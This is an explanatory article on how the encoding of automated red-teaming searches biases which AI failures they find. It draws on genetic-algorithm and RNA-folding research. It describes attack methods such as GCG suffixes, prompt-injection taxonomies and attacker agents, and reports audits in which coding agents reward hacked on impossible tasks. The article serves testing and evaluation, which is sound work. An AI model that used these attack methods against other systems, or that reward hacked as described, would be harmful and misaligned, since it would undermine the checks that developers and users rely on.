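# How the parameterization of an automated red-teaming search affects which AI failures it finds

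## What does an automated red-teaming program search through?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It groups the methods by how the attacks are produced. People write them in manual red-teaming, AI models or templates generate them in automated red-teaming, and some teams combine the two methods.

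An automated red-teaming program searches by proposing inputs, observing what the AI system does with them, and often using the outcome to choose the next ones. It must store each candidate in a form it can edit, such as a string of text, a few numbers, or an entry from a list. That form, together with the rule that turns it into an actual input, is the encoding (or parameterization) of the search. A single stored candidate is a code, and the input it produces is a test. The encoding affects which failures the search can find and how easily it finds them.

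The target is the AI system under test. The attacker is the program or model that proposes tests, and the judge is the program, model or person that decides whether the target failed. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case of one language model testing another. DeepMind's Gopher generated half a million opening questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller model judged the replies, and 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply.

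Attackers now rarely stop at the first draft of a prompt. *Value Probes* (2026) traces the development from earlier work to programs that refine a prompt over many rounds, branch the refinements into a tree, or search over whole conversations. Many targets are now agents, which are models that read email, run code and use other tools for a user. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the attacker is also an agent, and it uses the record of each attempt to choose the next. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play.

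To count failures, a tester has to decide which ones belong to the same kind, or failure class. Testers define these classes differently. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) classifies an injection by its consequence, its method and the location of the hidden text. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies it only by how the attacker constructs the text. Suppose two calendar entries use the same construction, but one makes the agent send an email and the other makes it delete a file. They would count as two failures under *ASPIRE*'s classification but only one under *AutoPI*'s.

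### From code to verdict

ASPIRE, a Google system, keeps the steps of a test unusually separate. Its code is a triple of a consequence, a method and an environment, for example an unauthorised email, a planted action item and the user's calendar. A language model turns the triple into a test by writing the calendar entry and a harmless user request, such as reviewing the schedule and handling any follow-ups. The target then reads the calendar and acts. Fixed rules check whether it sent the email, and a second model helps with unclear cases. ASPIRE confirms a vulnerability only if the record also connects the planted text to the email. The same triple could yield many different calendar entries, so one failed attempt does not rule out the vulnerability, and He and colleagues do not treat it as proof of security.

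People make some of the choices along this chain, and models make others. The researchers decided that a code should have those three parts. A preliminary analysis of the target's tools supplies most of the options for each part, and models pick the triples and write the tests. The target's developer decides which version of the system the testers may attack. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, the scenario also determines which text the attacker may write. Some tools now delegate more of these choices. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language and assembles the search from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers.

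The judge can distort the result under any encoding. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If the target truly fails in a share α of cases, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. In their example two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other.

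### Four kinds of encoding

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The attack method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses a string of tokens as its code. It attaches the string to a harmful request and swaps tokens one position at a time, guided by the target's gradients. The string usually goes at the end of the request, and this placement is part of the encoding. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, optimised strings for both ends of 100 harmful requests. On one Qwen model, the attack worked for 45% of requests with the string at the end and 60% with it at the start; on a Mistral model, the figures were 94% and 71%. Neither position is best for every target, so a tester who uses only one will judge some targets safer than they are. Filters narrow the search further. The GCG set-up in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language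 Models* (2025) excludes non-ASCII tokens and normally discards any string whose tokens change when it is converted to text and back.

A template is a sentence with slots, and its code is the choice of template plus the words for each slot. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) filled each template with up to five sets of entities and had the models answer without random sampling, so that only the wording of the prompt differed. For Apertus-70B, every fill produced an unsafe answer in 5.8% of templates, compared with an expected 0.14% if the fills had caused failures independently. The template itself therefore affects whether the model fails. But other templates produced unsafe answers with only some fills, and a tester who tried one fill per template would miss a large share of them.

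Lists are simpler still. In AutoPI, the code is an entry in a taxonomy of 132 sub-techniques, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes, and a model writes an injection for each entry to suit the scenario. Other lists contain scenarios. Petri, a tool in which one model audits another, comes with 181 seed instructions, each describing a kind of audit. For its scaling experiments, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removed 32 of them as unsuitable and drew 50 at random from the rest. That was reasonable for a study of realism, but a team using the same 50 to look for failures would miss any that only the other 131 could reveal.

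A test of a driving system is usually a list of numbers for a simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a road by the angle and length of each segment, and a program draws a smooth curve through the resulting points. A five-segment road takes ten numbers. The search edits a road by, for example, turning its last segment 10 degrees or swapping tail ends with another road. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) uses four numbers: how many turns the road has, its average curvature, the type of disturbance to the camera image, and the strength of that disturbance. A search over the ten numbers can put a sharp bend immediately after a gentle one, but a search over the turn count and average curvature leaves the order of the bends to the road generator.

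### The implicit encoding of an attacker model

When a language model writes the tests freely, without predefined slots or a list, the encoding consists of the model's weights, prompt and sampling settings. Together these make some texts likely and others very unlikely. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines its test generator as a model, a set of prompt templates and a list of settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

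The attacker built by Perez and colleagues shows how much such details exclude. Its basic prompt was the start of a list of questions to ask someone. It sampled each token from only the most likely ones, which together held 95% of the probability. The program then cut each text after the first question mark and rejected texts without one, which ruled out any attack phrased as a statement.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that the same target can look much more or less prone to reward hacking depending on the attacker's context. They used Petri to test coding agents, changed only the material available to the attacker, and had three models score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10, generally over 20 audits per condition. Reward hacking here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Access to an outside codebase lowered the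 average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of attacker and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another; the other two pairings scored near the minimum either way. Records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise also appeared when the attacker got only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, so the records probably helped mainly by suggesting what kind of scenario to build. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

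### The induced distribution

Suppose that a program draws codes at random and does not yet learn from the results. Some tests will come up more often than others. These frequencies are the induced distribution of the encoding. If c is a code, x is a test and g is the rule that turns codes into tests, then

P(x) = Σ P(c), summed over all codes c for which g(c) = x.

The probability of a test is the sum of the probabilities of the codes that produce it. If the rule involves chance, as when a model writes the test, each term becomes P(c) × P(x | c). The probability of a failure class is the sum of the probabilities of its tests. So if a list has ten techniques and seven are varieties of role-play, a program that picks evenly from the list will use role-play in 70% of its tests, although nobody chose that proportion.

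Tokens are a real example of redundancy, because a model can spell the same word with several different token sequences. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) write the probability of a text as the sum of the probabilities of all its token sequences. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, but most of the probability is on one standard sequence, because models train on that one. The theory of redundancy starts by counting a test's codes, but this example shows that the count is not enough unless the program draws every code equally often.

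### Success rate and coverage

Attack success rate can mean the share of attempts in which the target fails, or the share of scenarios in which it fails at least once, and these two rates can differ widely. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that allowed 392 attempts per goal. If a target fails in 1% of attempts, the chance that it fails at least once in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

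Coverage is the share of a stated list of failure classes in which the search found a failure (some authors count the classes it tried). Suppose two attackers are tested on 100 scenarios, and the list contains 20 techniques. Attacker A breaks 90 scenarios, always with the same technique. Attacker B breaks 40, four with each of ten techniques. A's success rate per scenario is 90% and B's is 40%, but A covers 5% of the list and B covers 50%. If the developer completely fixes A's technique, A's success rate drops to zero, while B still breaks at least 36 scenarios. A's results also contain no information about the other 19 techniques.

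Perez and colleagues trained an attacker that behaved much like attacker A. After reinforcement learning, it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". In ASPIRE, He and colleagues measured both the success rate and the number of distinct vulnerabilities found. A version that only reworked candidates from the preliminary analysis succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a version that only looked for new ones succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. The full system, which does both, succeeded in 52.4% and found 96, so a search can find a wider range of vulnerabilities without succeeding less often. The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. Damianakis and Psounis point out that, of three defences in the ASPIRE experiments, the one that lowered the success rate most removed 12.5%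 of the distinct vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%.

A coverage measure is only as informative as its list of categories. Wei and colleagues use six categories and count one as covered once a single test in it scores above a threshold. A search could cover all six and leave most of the techniques within them untried.

### How an encoding hides a failure

An encoding can make a search miss a failure in three ways: no code produces the failure, few codes produce it, or the search's edits do not lead to a code that produces it.

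A search cannot reach a test that its encoding cannot express. AutoPI builds each injection from one sub-technique, although the median injection in curated collections combines three techniques, so its list contains no test for a weakness that only a combination exposes. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) comes close to testing reachability directly. It had a coding agent improve an attack program against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds and varied only the edits the agent could make. In the last 13 rounds, the average success rate per attempt was 46% when the agent could change only numbers, 64% when it could also add technique templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. The program could choose its technique according to the type of harm only in the last case. This is one target, and a higher success rate does not prove that the extra successes belong to new failure classes,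 but the narrower encodings did level off early.

A failure with few codes is reachable but rare. If its class has one chance in 10,000 under the induced distribution, 1,000 independent draws have about a 90% chance of missing it. Perez and colleagues expected a biased attacker to put less probability on some topics and groups, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to compensate. A narrower search can sometimes do better. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but resisted an attacker confined to a single technique in only 36%. The general attacker may have seldom tried that technique or may have given up on it too soon, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

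The last case depends on the path of the search. The agent in AutoRISE keeps an edit only if the score rises. If a failure needs two changes, and either one alone weakens the attack, the agent would undo the first change before it could try the second. Reaching such a failure therefore depends heavily on locality, the degree to which small edits to a code make small changes in the test. More attempts will turn up rare failures and may get a search past a step that lowers the score, but they cannot produce a test that has no code.

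## How does an encoding favour some solutions by giving them more codes?

A program that draws codes at random rarely finds a failure that has few codes. Most search programs also keep the candidates that score well and build new ones from them. Research on genetic algorithms, which are search programs modelled on biological evolution, shows that this often does not remove the bias against solutions with few codes. Genetic algorithms usually look for the single best solution to a problem, such as the shortest delivery route. In red-teaming, the solutions are the tests that make the target fail.

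### Populations and building blocks

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of N random codes. The program decodes each code, scores the result and selects high-scoring codes as parents. Crossover joins parts of two parents into a new code, and mutation makes a small random change to a code. After many rounds the codes become nearly identical, and the search ends.

A building block is a small group of features that raise the score together. If a driving system leaves its lane only when the road is wet and the lane markings are worn, those two features form one building block. In the theory, crossover combines whole blocks from different parents but does not create new ones. A block that is missing from the first population stays missing unless mutation produces it, and a block with few copies can disappear by chance.

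*Redundant Representations in Evolutionary Computation* (Rothlauf and Goldberg, 2003) analyses how redundancy changes this initial supply of blocks. Its model assumes that the search relies mainly on crossover and less on mutation, and that redundancy is synonymous, meaning that the codes for one solution are very similar. If those codes are scattered across the encoding, small edits have less predictable effects and the model does not apply.

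### How the number of codes changes the population a search needs

The model describes an encoding by its order of redundancy, k_r:

k_r = log(number of codes) / log(number of solutions).

When codes and solutions are both strings of bits, k_r is the number of code bits per solution bit. A building block of k solution bits has 2^k possible values, and there are 2^(k·k_r) combinations of code bits that produce them. Let r be the number of combinations that produce the best value. A random population of N codes then contains on average

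x₀ = N · r / 2^(k·k_r)

copies of that value.

Whether this supply is enough depends on selection. When a code with the best value of a block competes against a code with the strongest rival value, the better one usually wins. It does not always win, because all the other blocks in the two codes affect their scores too. Let p be its chance of winning and q = 1 − p its chance of losing. The number of copies then rises and falls like the money of a gambler with a slight edge, and the search loses the value for good if the copies run out. In a large population, the chance of this is roughly

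α ≈ (q/p)^x₀.

Each extra starting copy cuts the chance of failure, α, by the same factor. Bringing α down to a chosen level takes a fixed number of starting copies, so the required population is proportional to 2^(k·k_r) / r, or 2^(k_r) / r for a block of one bit.

Uniform redundancy therefore has no effect. It gives every value of the block 2^(k·(k_r − 1)) combinations, so the ratio is 2^k, the same as in an encoding with no redundancy. The required population changes only when the best value has more or less than an equal share of the codes.

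### The voting experiment

*Population Sizing for the Redundant Trivial Voting Mapping* (Rothlauf, 2003) tested these predictions. The voting mapping gives each solution bit its own group of code bits, and the majority of the group decides the value. Rothlauf also tried other thresholds. With three code bits, four of the eight combinations make the solution bit a 1 under majority vote. Seven do if a single 1 is enough, and only one does if all three must be 1.

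The task, called one-max, was to find a string of 150 ones, and the score was the number of ones in the solution. With three code bits for each solution bit, a code was 450 bits long. One-max is very easy for a genetic algorithm, so little besides the encoding could explain a poor result. The program used crossover but no mutation, and Rothlauf averaged the results over 250 runs. Majority vote ended with the same proportion of correct bits as an encoding without redundancy. Performance improved when seven of the eight three-bit combinations stood for a one, and it fell when only one combination did. Encodings with two and four code bits per solution bit gave the same pattern.

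For a population of 30, the model's equations predict about 94% correct bits under majority vote, over 99% when seven combinations give the wanted value, and 50% when only one does. With one combination, the search would need a population four times as large to match majority vote.

The skew compounds when a good solution needs several features at once. Rothlauf's other task had ten blocks of three bits. Each block scored best with three ones, but the scoring drew the search towards three zeros, which scored almost as well. All three bits must be one, so the share of codes that produce the best block is the cube of the share that produce a one in a single position. The share for the best block was 343 in 512 with the favourable threshold, 64 in 512 under majority vote and 1 in 512 with the unfavourable threshold, where performance dropped sharply.

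### A failure with one code in 4,096

Suppose the same mapping is used to search for failures in a driving system. Each test has four yes-or-no features: rain, darkness, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. Three code bits control each feature, which is present if at least one of its bits is 1. A designer might choose this rule so that most tests are demanding. The 12 bits give 4,096 codes for 16 possible tests. The scene with all four features has 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 codes, while the scene with none of them has one.

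| Features present | Number of tests | Codes per test | Chance that a given test appears in 100 draws | In 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2,401 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 343 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 49 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 16% | 82% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.4% | 22% |
| Any, with uniform redundancy | 16 | 256 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Now suppose the system fails only on the clear, bright, empty road, where it brakes hard for a shadow. In 1,000 random draws, the program would produce the scene with all four features about 586 times. Its chance of producing the failing test at least once would be 1 − (4,095/4,096)^1,000, or about 22%. To have a 95% chance of finding the failure, it would need about 12,300 draws. With 16 equally likely tests, 47 draws would be enough.

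This search will most likely report no failures in 1,000 tests. With only 16 possible tests, the tester could notice that one or two never came up, but nobody can check this way when an encoding has more tests than anyone can list. Learning from the results may not help either. If the score records only whether the system failed, every test before the first failure scores the same, which gives the program nothing to learn from. It would need a graded score, such as how hard the car braked, that rose as features disappeared from the scene.

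### Extra codes require knowledge of where to look

The encoding in the example would work very well if the system failed in the rainy, dark and crowded scene. But the tests' shares of the codes add up to one, so giving one test a larger share leaves less for the others. Suppose that exactly one of the 16 tests fails and the tester has no idea which. With 100 draws, the skewed encoding has on average a 62% chance of finding it, and a uniform one has a 99.8% chance. The uniform encoding has the better chance for any number of draws above one, because extra draws raise the chance of finding a rare test much more than that of finding a common one.

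Rothlauf also concluded from the voting experiments that this kind of redundancy improves a genetic algorithm only if someone knows the structure of the best solution and builds an encoding that favours it. Rothlauf found no general benefit from redundant encodings, which some earlier researchers had hoped would make it easier for a population to evolve, and argued that their effect on the initial supply matters more.

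In *Cover-Encodings of Fitness Landscapes*, Klemm, Mehta and Stadler (2018) look for encodings that make good solutions easier to find. They face the same requirement, that a mapping can give better solutions more codes only if it depends on the function that scores the solutions. In their method, each code stands for a restricted version of the problem, and a rule of thumb fills in a good solution to it. The rule of thumb supplies the knowledge of what a good solution looks like. In simulations on problems such as the travelling salesman problem, simple searches using this method reached the best solution.

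Red-teaming programs such as AutoPI have a similar form, in which a language model fills in the attack for each listed technique. The model presumably learned much of how to write strong attacks from attacks that people have already described. Such an encoding suits a developer who wants to check that a known weakness is gone. When the failure is unknown, nobody can say beforehand which attacks should get more codes, because the search is meant to find that out.

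Red-teaming also has a different measure of success from Rothlauf's experiments. A genetic algorithm succeeds if it finds the one best solution, whereas a tester usually wants to know about every serious failure. Extra codes for one failure class can therefore raise the attack success rate while lowering coverage. A tester with good evidence that rain is dangerous should still test more rainy scenes. But that evidence is little help in predicting other kinds of failure, so it makes sense to reserve some draws for scenes that nobody suspects. The tester can do this by reweighting the draws, provided they can work out how many codes each test has.

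### Uneven maps in biology

Rothlauf made the voting mapping uneven on purpose, but biologists find similar unevenness in genotype–phenotype maps, which nobody designed to be uneven. These maps are the rules by which a genetic sequence (the genotype) produces a physical form (the phenotype). The sequence corresponds to a code and the form to a test. One of the best-studied examples is RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letter that folds into a shape. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, counted only 11,219 shapes for the roughly 1.1 trillion sequences of length 20, and most sequences fold into a small minority of the shapes.

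The skew is common, but its size varies widely. In *A tractable genotype-phenotype map for the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure*, Greenbury, Johnston and colleagues (2013) compared several maps by the share of forms that accounts for 95% of the sequences. That share was 3% in their largest model of self-assembling tiles, 23% for RNA of length 15, and 68% in a simple model of protein folding. Knowing only that an encoding is redundant is therefore not enough to tell how skewed it is.

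Schaper and Louis also studied a kind of search that Rothlauf's model leaves out. Their simulated populations changed by mutation alone, with no crossover, which is closer to a red-teaming program that edits one prompt at a time. If φ is the chance that a mutation of the current shape produces a particular new one, the median time until that shape first appears is approximately

T = ln 2 / (N · L · μ · φ),

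where N is the size of the population, L the length of the sequence and μ the mutation rate per letter. A shape that is a thousand times less likely to arise takes a thousand times longer to appear. The chance φ is roughly proportional to the shape's share of all sequences, although there are exceptions. From one common starting shape, no single mutation led to 2,580 of the 11,219 shapes, and some of those were not rare overall.

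In one simulation, a population of 100 started from that shape and ran for two billion generations. The most frequent new shapes appeared after about a thousand generations. By the end, over 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced had not appeared. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than 10 trillion generations.

Selection did not correct the skew. In another simulation, two new shapes were both fitter than the starting one, but mutations produced one of them about 45 times as often as the other. The frequent shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter. Schaper and Louis call this "the arrival of the frequent". Similarly, a red-teaming program that only refines the first successful attack it finds could settle on a common, mild failure and never find a rare, severe one. This is an inference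 from the RNA model, and a program that restarts often or keeps many different candidates would be less exposed.

### Why simple outcomes tend to have more codes

Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, found the same skew in an artificial search. Each code was a six-instruction computer program that computed a logical function of three inputs. There are 64 trillion such programs but only 256 functions. In a random sample of a billion programs, the function that always returns "false" came up almost 109 million times, while 17 functions never came up. Hu and colleagues then searched for three target functions, which had about 46 million, 3,130 and 772 codes in the sample. The searches accepted any edit that did not lower the score. For the two rarer targets, many searches of 2,000 steps ended at a function close to the target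 without reaching it.

The functions with many codes were generally the simple ones, because they leave more instructions free to vary. If a function needs only two of the six instructions, the other four can vary freely, which allows up to 200^4, or 1.6 billion, variants of the same working program. A function that needs five instructions leaves only one free, so it has at most 200 variants.

Similar arithmetic should apply to an attack that uses a string of tokens. Suppose a particular three-token phrase makes a target fail, whatever surrounds it. In a 20-token string, the other 17 tokens can be anything. A failure that requires ten exact tokens leaves only ten free, so it has far fewer codes. In real targets, however, surrounding tokens can disturb the effect of a phrase. Methods such as GCG also follow gradients instead of drawing strings at random, so they may reach some failures faster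 than the counts suggest.

A more general result comes from the mathematics of information. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an outcome x. For many maps, the probability of getting x from a random code has an upper limit of the form

P(x) ≤ C · 2^(−K(x)),

where C is a constant. Each additional bit of complexity halves the limit. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), the limit works well for systems as different as RNA folding, coupled differential equations and a model of financial trading. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, used this reasoning to explain why simple and symmetrical structures are so common in living things. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*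 extends the finding to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins devised as a simple model of how bodies develop, but clear evidence from real development is harder to get.

The formula sets only an upper limit on an outcome's probability, so although complex outcomes must be rare, simple ones can be rare too. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes such maps as typically having many simple, rare outcomes. A tester therefore cannot assume that a search has found all the simple failures.

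### How far the comparison with red-teaming holds

The bias towards simplicity requires many outcomes, far more codes than outcomes, and a simple map from codes to outcomes. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) cautions that, even then, nobody fully understands which systems will show the bias. The rule that turns a list of angles and lengths into a simulated road is a short program, so such an encoding could plausibly favour simple roads. A plain list with one entry per technique has no redundancy until something expands the entries into tests.

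Language-model attackers fit the conditions worst. A model with billions of weights is a very complicated map, and an arbitrarily complicated map can make any outcome common, even a complex one. An attacker model may produce a long role-play story more readily than a short, odd phrase because its training data contained many such stories. Its outputs can still be heavily skewed, but the theory gives no reason to expect simple attacks to come first. Rothlauf notes in a 2011 tutorial that bias can also come from the operations a search uses to edit its codes, not only from the encoding.

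A test that is rare in a red-teaming search can be common in use. In the driving example, the scene with a single code is an empty road on a clear day. Missing rare forms may matter less in evolution. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that randomly chosen RNA sequences have much the same range of properties as RNA found in nature. This suggests that common shapes are often good enough, and that evolution may lose little by missing the rare ones. The argument does not transfer to red-teaming, because evolution draws its variants from the map that biologists study, while the users of an AI system do not draw their inputs from a tester's encoding.

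## What happens when a small edit to the code changes the whole test?

Once a search starts editing its best codes, its findings depend on how an edit changes the test as well as on how many codes each test has. Suppose a driving test ends in a near-collision. The program can work towards a collision if an edit changes the scene slightly, but if an edit replaces the whole scene, the near-collision doesn't help the program find one.

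Locality compares two distances. The distance between two codes is the number of the search's own edits that separate them. For strings of bits, where an edit flips one bit, it is the number of positions in which the strings differ. The distance between two tests depends on what the tester cares about, such as the difference in a pedestrian's speed. Correia (2016), in *New insights on neutral binary representations for evolutionary optimization*, gives Rothlauf's measure of locality as

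d_m = Σ |d(x₁, x₂) − d_min|.

The sum d_m covers every pair of codes one edit apart. For each pair, x₁ and x₂ are the tests that the codes produce, and d_min is the smallest distance between any two different tests. If d_m is zero, every edit leads to a neighbouring test, so a low d_m means high locality.

### Writing 7 and 8 in bits

Suppose a four-bit number from 0 to 15 sets when a pedestrian steps into the road. The car hits the pedestrian only at setting 8, and the closer the setting is to 8, the narrower the miss. The search program flips one bit at a time and keeps the change only if it brings the car closer to a collision.

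In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so all four bits differ. Consecutive numbers differ in exactly one bit in Gray code, which *Application of Quantum Computers in Foreign Exchange Reserves Management* (2022) sets out for four-bit numbers. A number's Gray code keeps the first bit of its binary form, then has a 1 wherever a binary bit differs from the one to its left and a 0 elsewhere.

| Encoding | Code for 7 | Code for 8 | Bits that differ | Settings one flip away from 7 |
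|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary | 0111 | 1000 | 4 | 3, 5, 6, 15 |
| Gray code | 0100 | 1100 | 1 | 0, 4, 6, 8 |

In ordinary binary, a program that has reached 7 is stuck, because every flip takes it further from 8. In Gray code, one of the four flips leads to the failure at 8. *The search for spinning black hole binaries in mock LISA data* (2010) describes the same obstacle in a genetic algorithm for astronomy, where moving from 011111 to 100000 takes six flips. One remedy was to alternate between Gray code and binary, because their awkward boundaries lie in different places. Another was to change the number itself by a small random amount.

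Shastri and Frachtenberg (2020) proved in *Revisiting Locality in Binary-Integer Representations* that ordinary binary has no worse locality than any Gray code. With four bits, a flip in ordinary binary changes the setting by 1, 2, 4 or 8, which is 3.75 on average. The average for the Gray code in the table is also 3.75, and one of its flips changes the setting from 0 to 15. Rothlauf's d_m is 88 for both. Gray code guarantees that the program can make any one-step change to the setting with a single flip, but a single flip can still make a large change. d_m measures only the size of the changes that single flips make.

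Gray code also helps only when neighbouring settings have similar scores. *On Monotonic Hamming Sphere Landscapes* (2026) points out that, across all 40,320 ways to rank eight settings from best to worst, ordinary binary and Gray code give a search the same total number of places to get stuck. On more regular problems, Gray code often does better. In *Learning Probability Distributions for Black-Box Optimization with Projected Entangled Pair States* (2026), it came closer to the optimum on 10 of 13 test functions, though the difference shrank on larger versions of the problems. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026) recommends Gray code but describes the role of locality as unresolved.

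### From guided search to random search

A guided search works only if a test's score helps predict the scores of tests one edit away. Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no features, the target fails only when all 20 have the right value, and the score is the number that do. If each code bit controls one feature, a program that flips one random bit at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 72 flips on average, even if it starts with every feature wrong. Now suppose someone assigns the same tests to the codes at random. Each test still has one code, but flipping a bit now produces an unrelated test. The score no longer guides the program toward the one failing test among 1,048,576, and if the program accepts only improvements, it will usually get stuck before finding that test.

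*Encoding Numerical Data for Generative Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) calculates that neighbouring numbers in such a random code differ in about half of their bits, compared with about two on average in ordinary binary. With 20-bit codes, a search program one step away from a failure would typically have to flip ten particular bits at once to reach it.

Redundancy can scramble a search in the same way when the codes for one test lie far apart. Rothlauf and Goldberg measure this by adding up the distances between all codes that share a test:

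Σ over tests x of ½ Σ d(c, c′),

where c and c′ run over all the different codes for x, and the half corrects for counting each pair twice. For encodings with the same numbers of codes and tests, a smaller total means more synonymous redundancy.

If three code bits decide whether it rains in a scene, the total depends on the rule. It is 16 if the first bit alone decides, 18 under majority vote, and 24 if it rains whenever the number of ones is odd. All three rules assign rain to four of the eight codes, so the initial-supply model treats them the same. But under the odd-number rule, every flip switches the rain on or off. Crossover can also lose the rain when it combines two rainy scenes. For example, 100 and 010 both mean rain, but swapping their last two bits gives 110 and 000, which both mean dry weather.

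### The dispute over neutral networks

Some researchers nevertheless wanted codes for the same solution to be spread widely, as long as single edits connected them. Such a connected set is called a neutral network. A search program can move through the network without losing a good solution, and it can reach different solutions from different points along the way.

Ebner, Shackleton and Shipman (2001), in *How neutral networks influence evolvability*, tested two redundant encodings of this kind. In one, the code described the wiring, rules and starting state of a small network of on-off cells. The program ran the network for 20 steps and took the final state as the solution. With 256 possible solutions, a direct eight-bit encoding has 8 others one flip away. In the network encoding, a walk of 100 neutral edits put about 150 solutions within reach. They then ran 100 searches with each encoding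 on a 16-bit problem with many local peaks, which are solutions that no single edit improves. The direct encoding soon got stuck, and both redundant encodings reached much higher scores. The same happened when they took a score with a single peak and shuffled its values at random among the solutions.

Correia notes that other researchers found no benefit from random redundancy. They tested an encoding based on random Boolean networks, the same type of on-off network, against a direct encoding in two programs that used only mutation. With a well-chosen mutation rate, the direct encoding did no worse. They concluded that random redundancy cannot be generally useful for optimisation. The direct encoding probably did no worse because a higher mutation rate sometimes flips several bits at once, which can move a search off a local peak without a neutral network.

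The number of reachable solutions is also an incomplete measure. Bullock showed in *Smooth Operator?* that the distribution of connections among solutions matters, because mutation may heavily favour some solutions. Toussaint defended neutral codes on different grounds in *Self-adaptive exploration in evolutionary search*. Two codes for the same solution can lead to different neighbours, so a search may drift towards the code whose edits suit the problem. This happened in Toussaint's simulations with one encoding based on a grammar.

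In *Developing Redundant Binary Representations for Genetic Search*, Fonseca and Correia deliberately designed their redundancy, drawing on the error-control codes engineers use to detect damaged messages. The method divides the bit strings into classes so that flipping any one bit moves a string to a different class. Each class contains one code for every solution, but the arrangement varies between classes, so the codes for one solution have different neighbours. With eight solution bits and three extra bits, some designs put 23 other solutions within one flip of a solution's codes, compared with 8 in the direct encoding. The codes for each solution still lay at least as close together as they would if the extra bits did nothing. These designs are counterexamples to Rothlauf and Goldberg's claim that synonymous redundancy could not increase the number of reachable solutions.

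Fonseca and Correia had no rule for choosing a design that suits a given problem. On a random 11-bit problem with 170 local peaks, Correia found that some designs with three extra bits reduced the number of peaks to 31, while others raised it to 191. A red-teamer whose encoding happens to be redundant therefore has no reason to assume that the redundancy helps.

### Failures with no near-failures around them

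A search can find one failure much more easily than another, even if both have the same number of codes. For example, a search might cover a million tests, each with one code, two of which are failures, A and B. Scores rise steadily towards A across the 10,000 tests around it, while every test around B looks perfectly safe. A program that starts at random and accepts only improvements will reach A from about one start in 100, but it has to hit B by luck, which takes on the order of a million tests. If it reports A many times and never reports B, the tester has learned how easy A is to reach, but almost nothing about whether B exists.

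Whether a failure is isolated depends partly on the encoding. In the pedestrian example, setting 8 is next to setting 7 in the simulator, but in ordinary binary it is one bit flip from 0, 9, 10 and 12, so a near miss at 9 leads the search to the failure at 8 and an equally near miss at 7 does not.

High locality can hurt a search when the score leads it away from failures. Suppose a car slows down as rain gets heavier, so near-collisions become rarer, but in the heaviest rain its camera stops working and it hits something. A search that moves in small steps will head toward dry roads. With a lower-locality encoding, the search might jump straight to the heaviest rain.

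Correia calculated how 12,819 designed encodings would perform on problems of increasing difficulty. On the easiest problems, where each bit contributes to the score independently, the best was a high-locality encoding whose three extra bits had no effect. As the bits interacted more, it became one of the worst, and encodings with lower locality did better. The best performers overall had intermediate locality. Locality, synonymity and the number of reachable solutions rose and fell together in these encodings, so Correia could not tell which was responsible. Shastri and Frachtenberg also found that weak locality can help while a search is exploring, and strong locality can help when it is refining what it has found.

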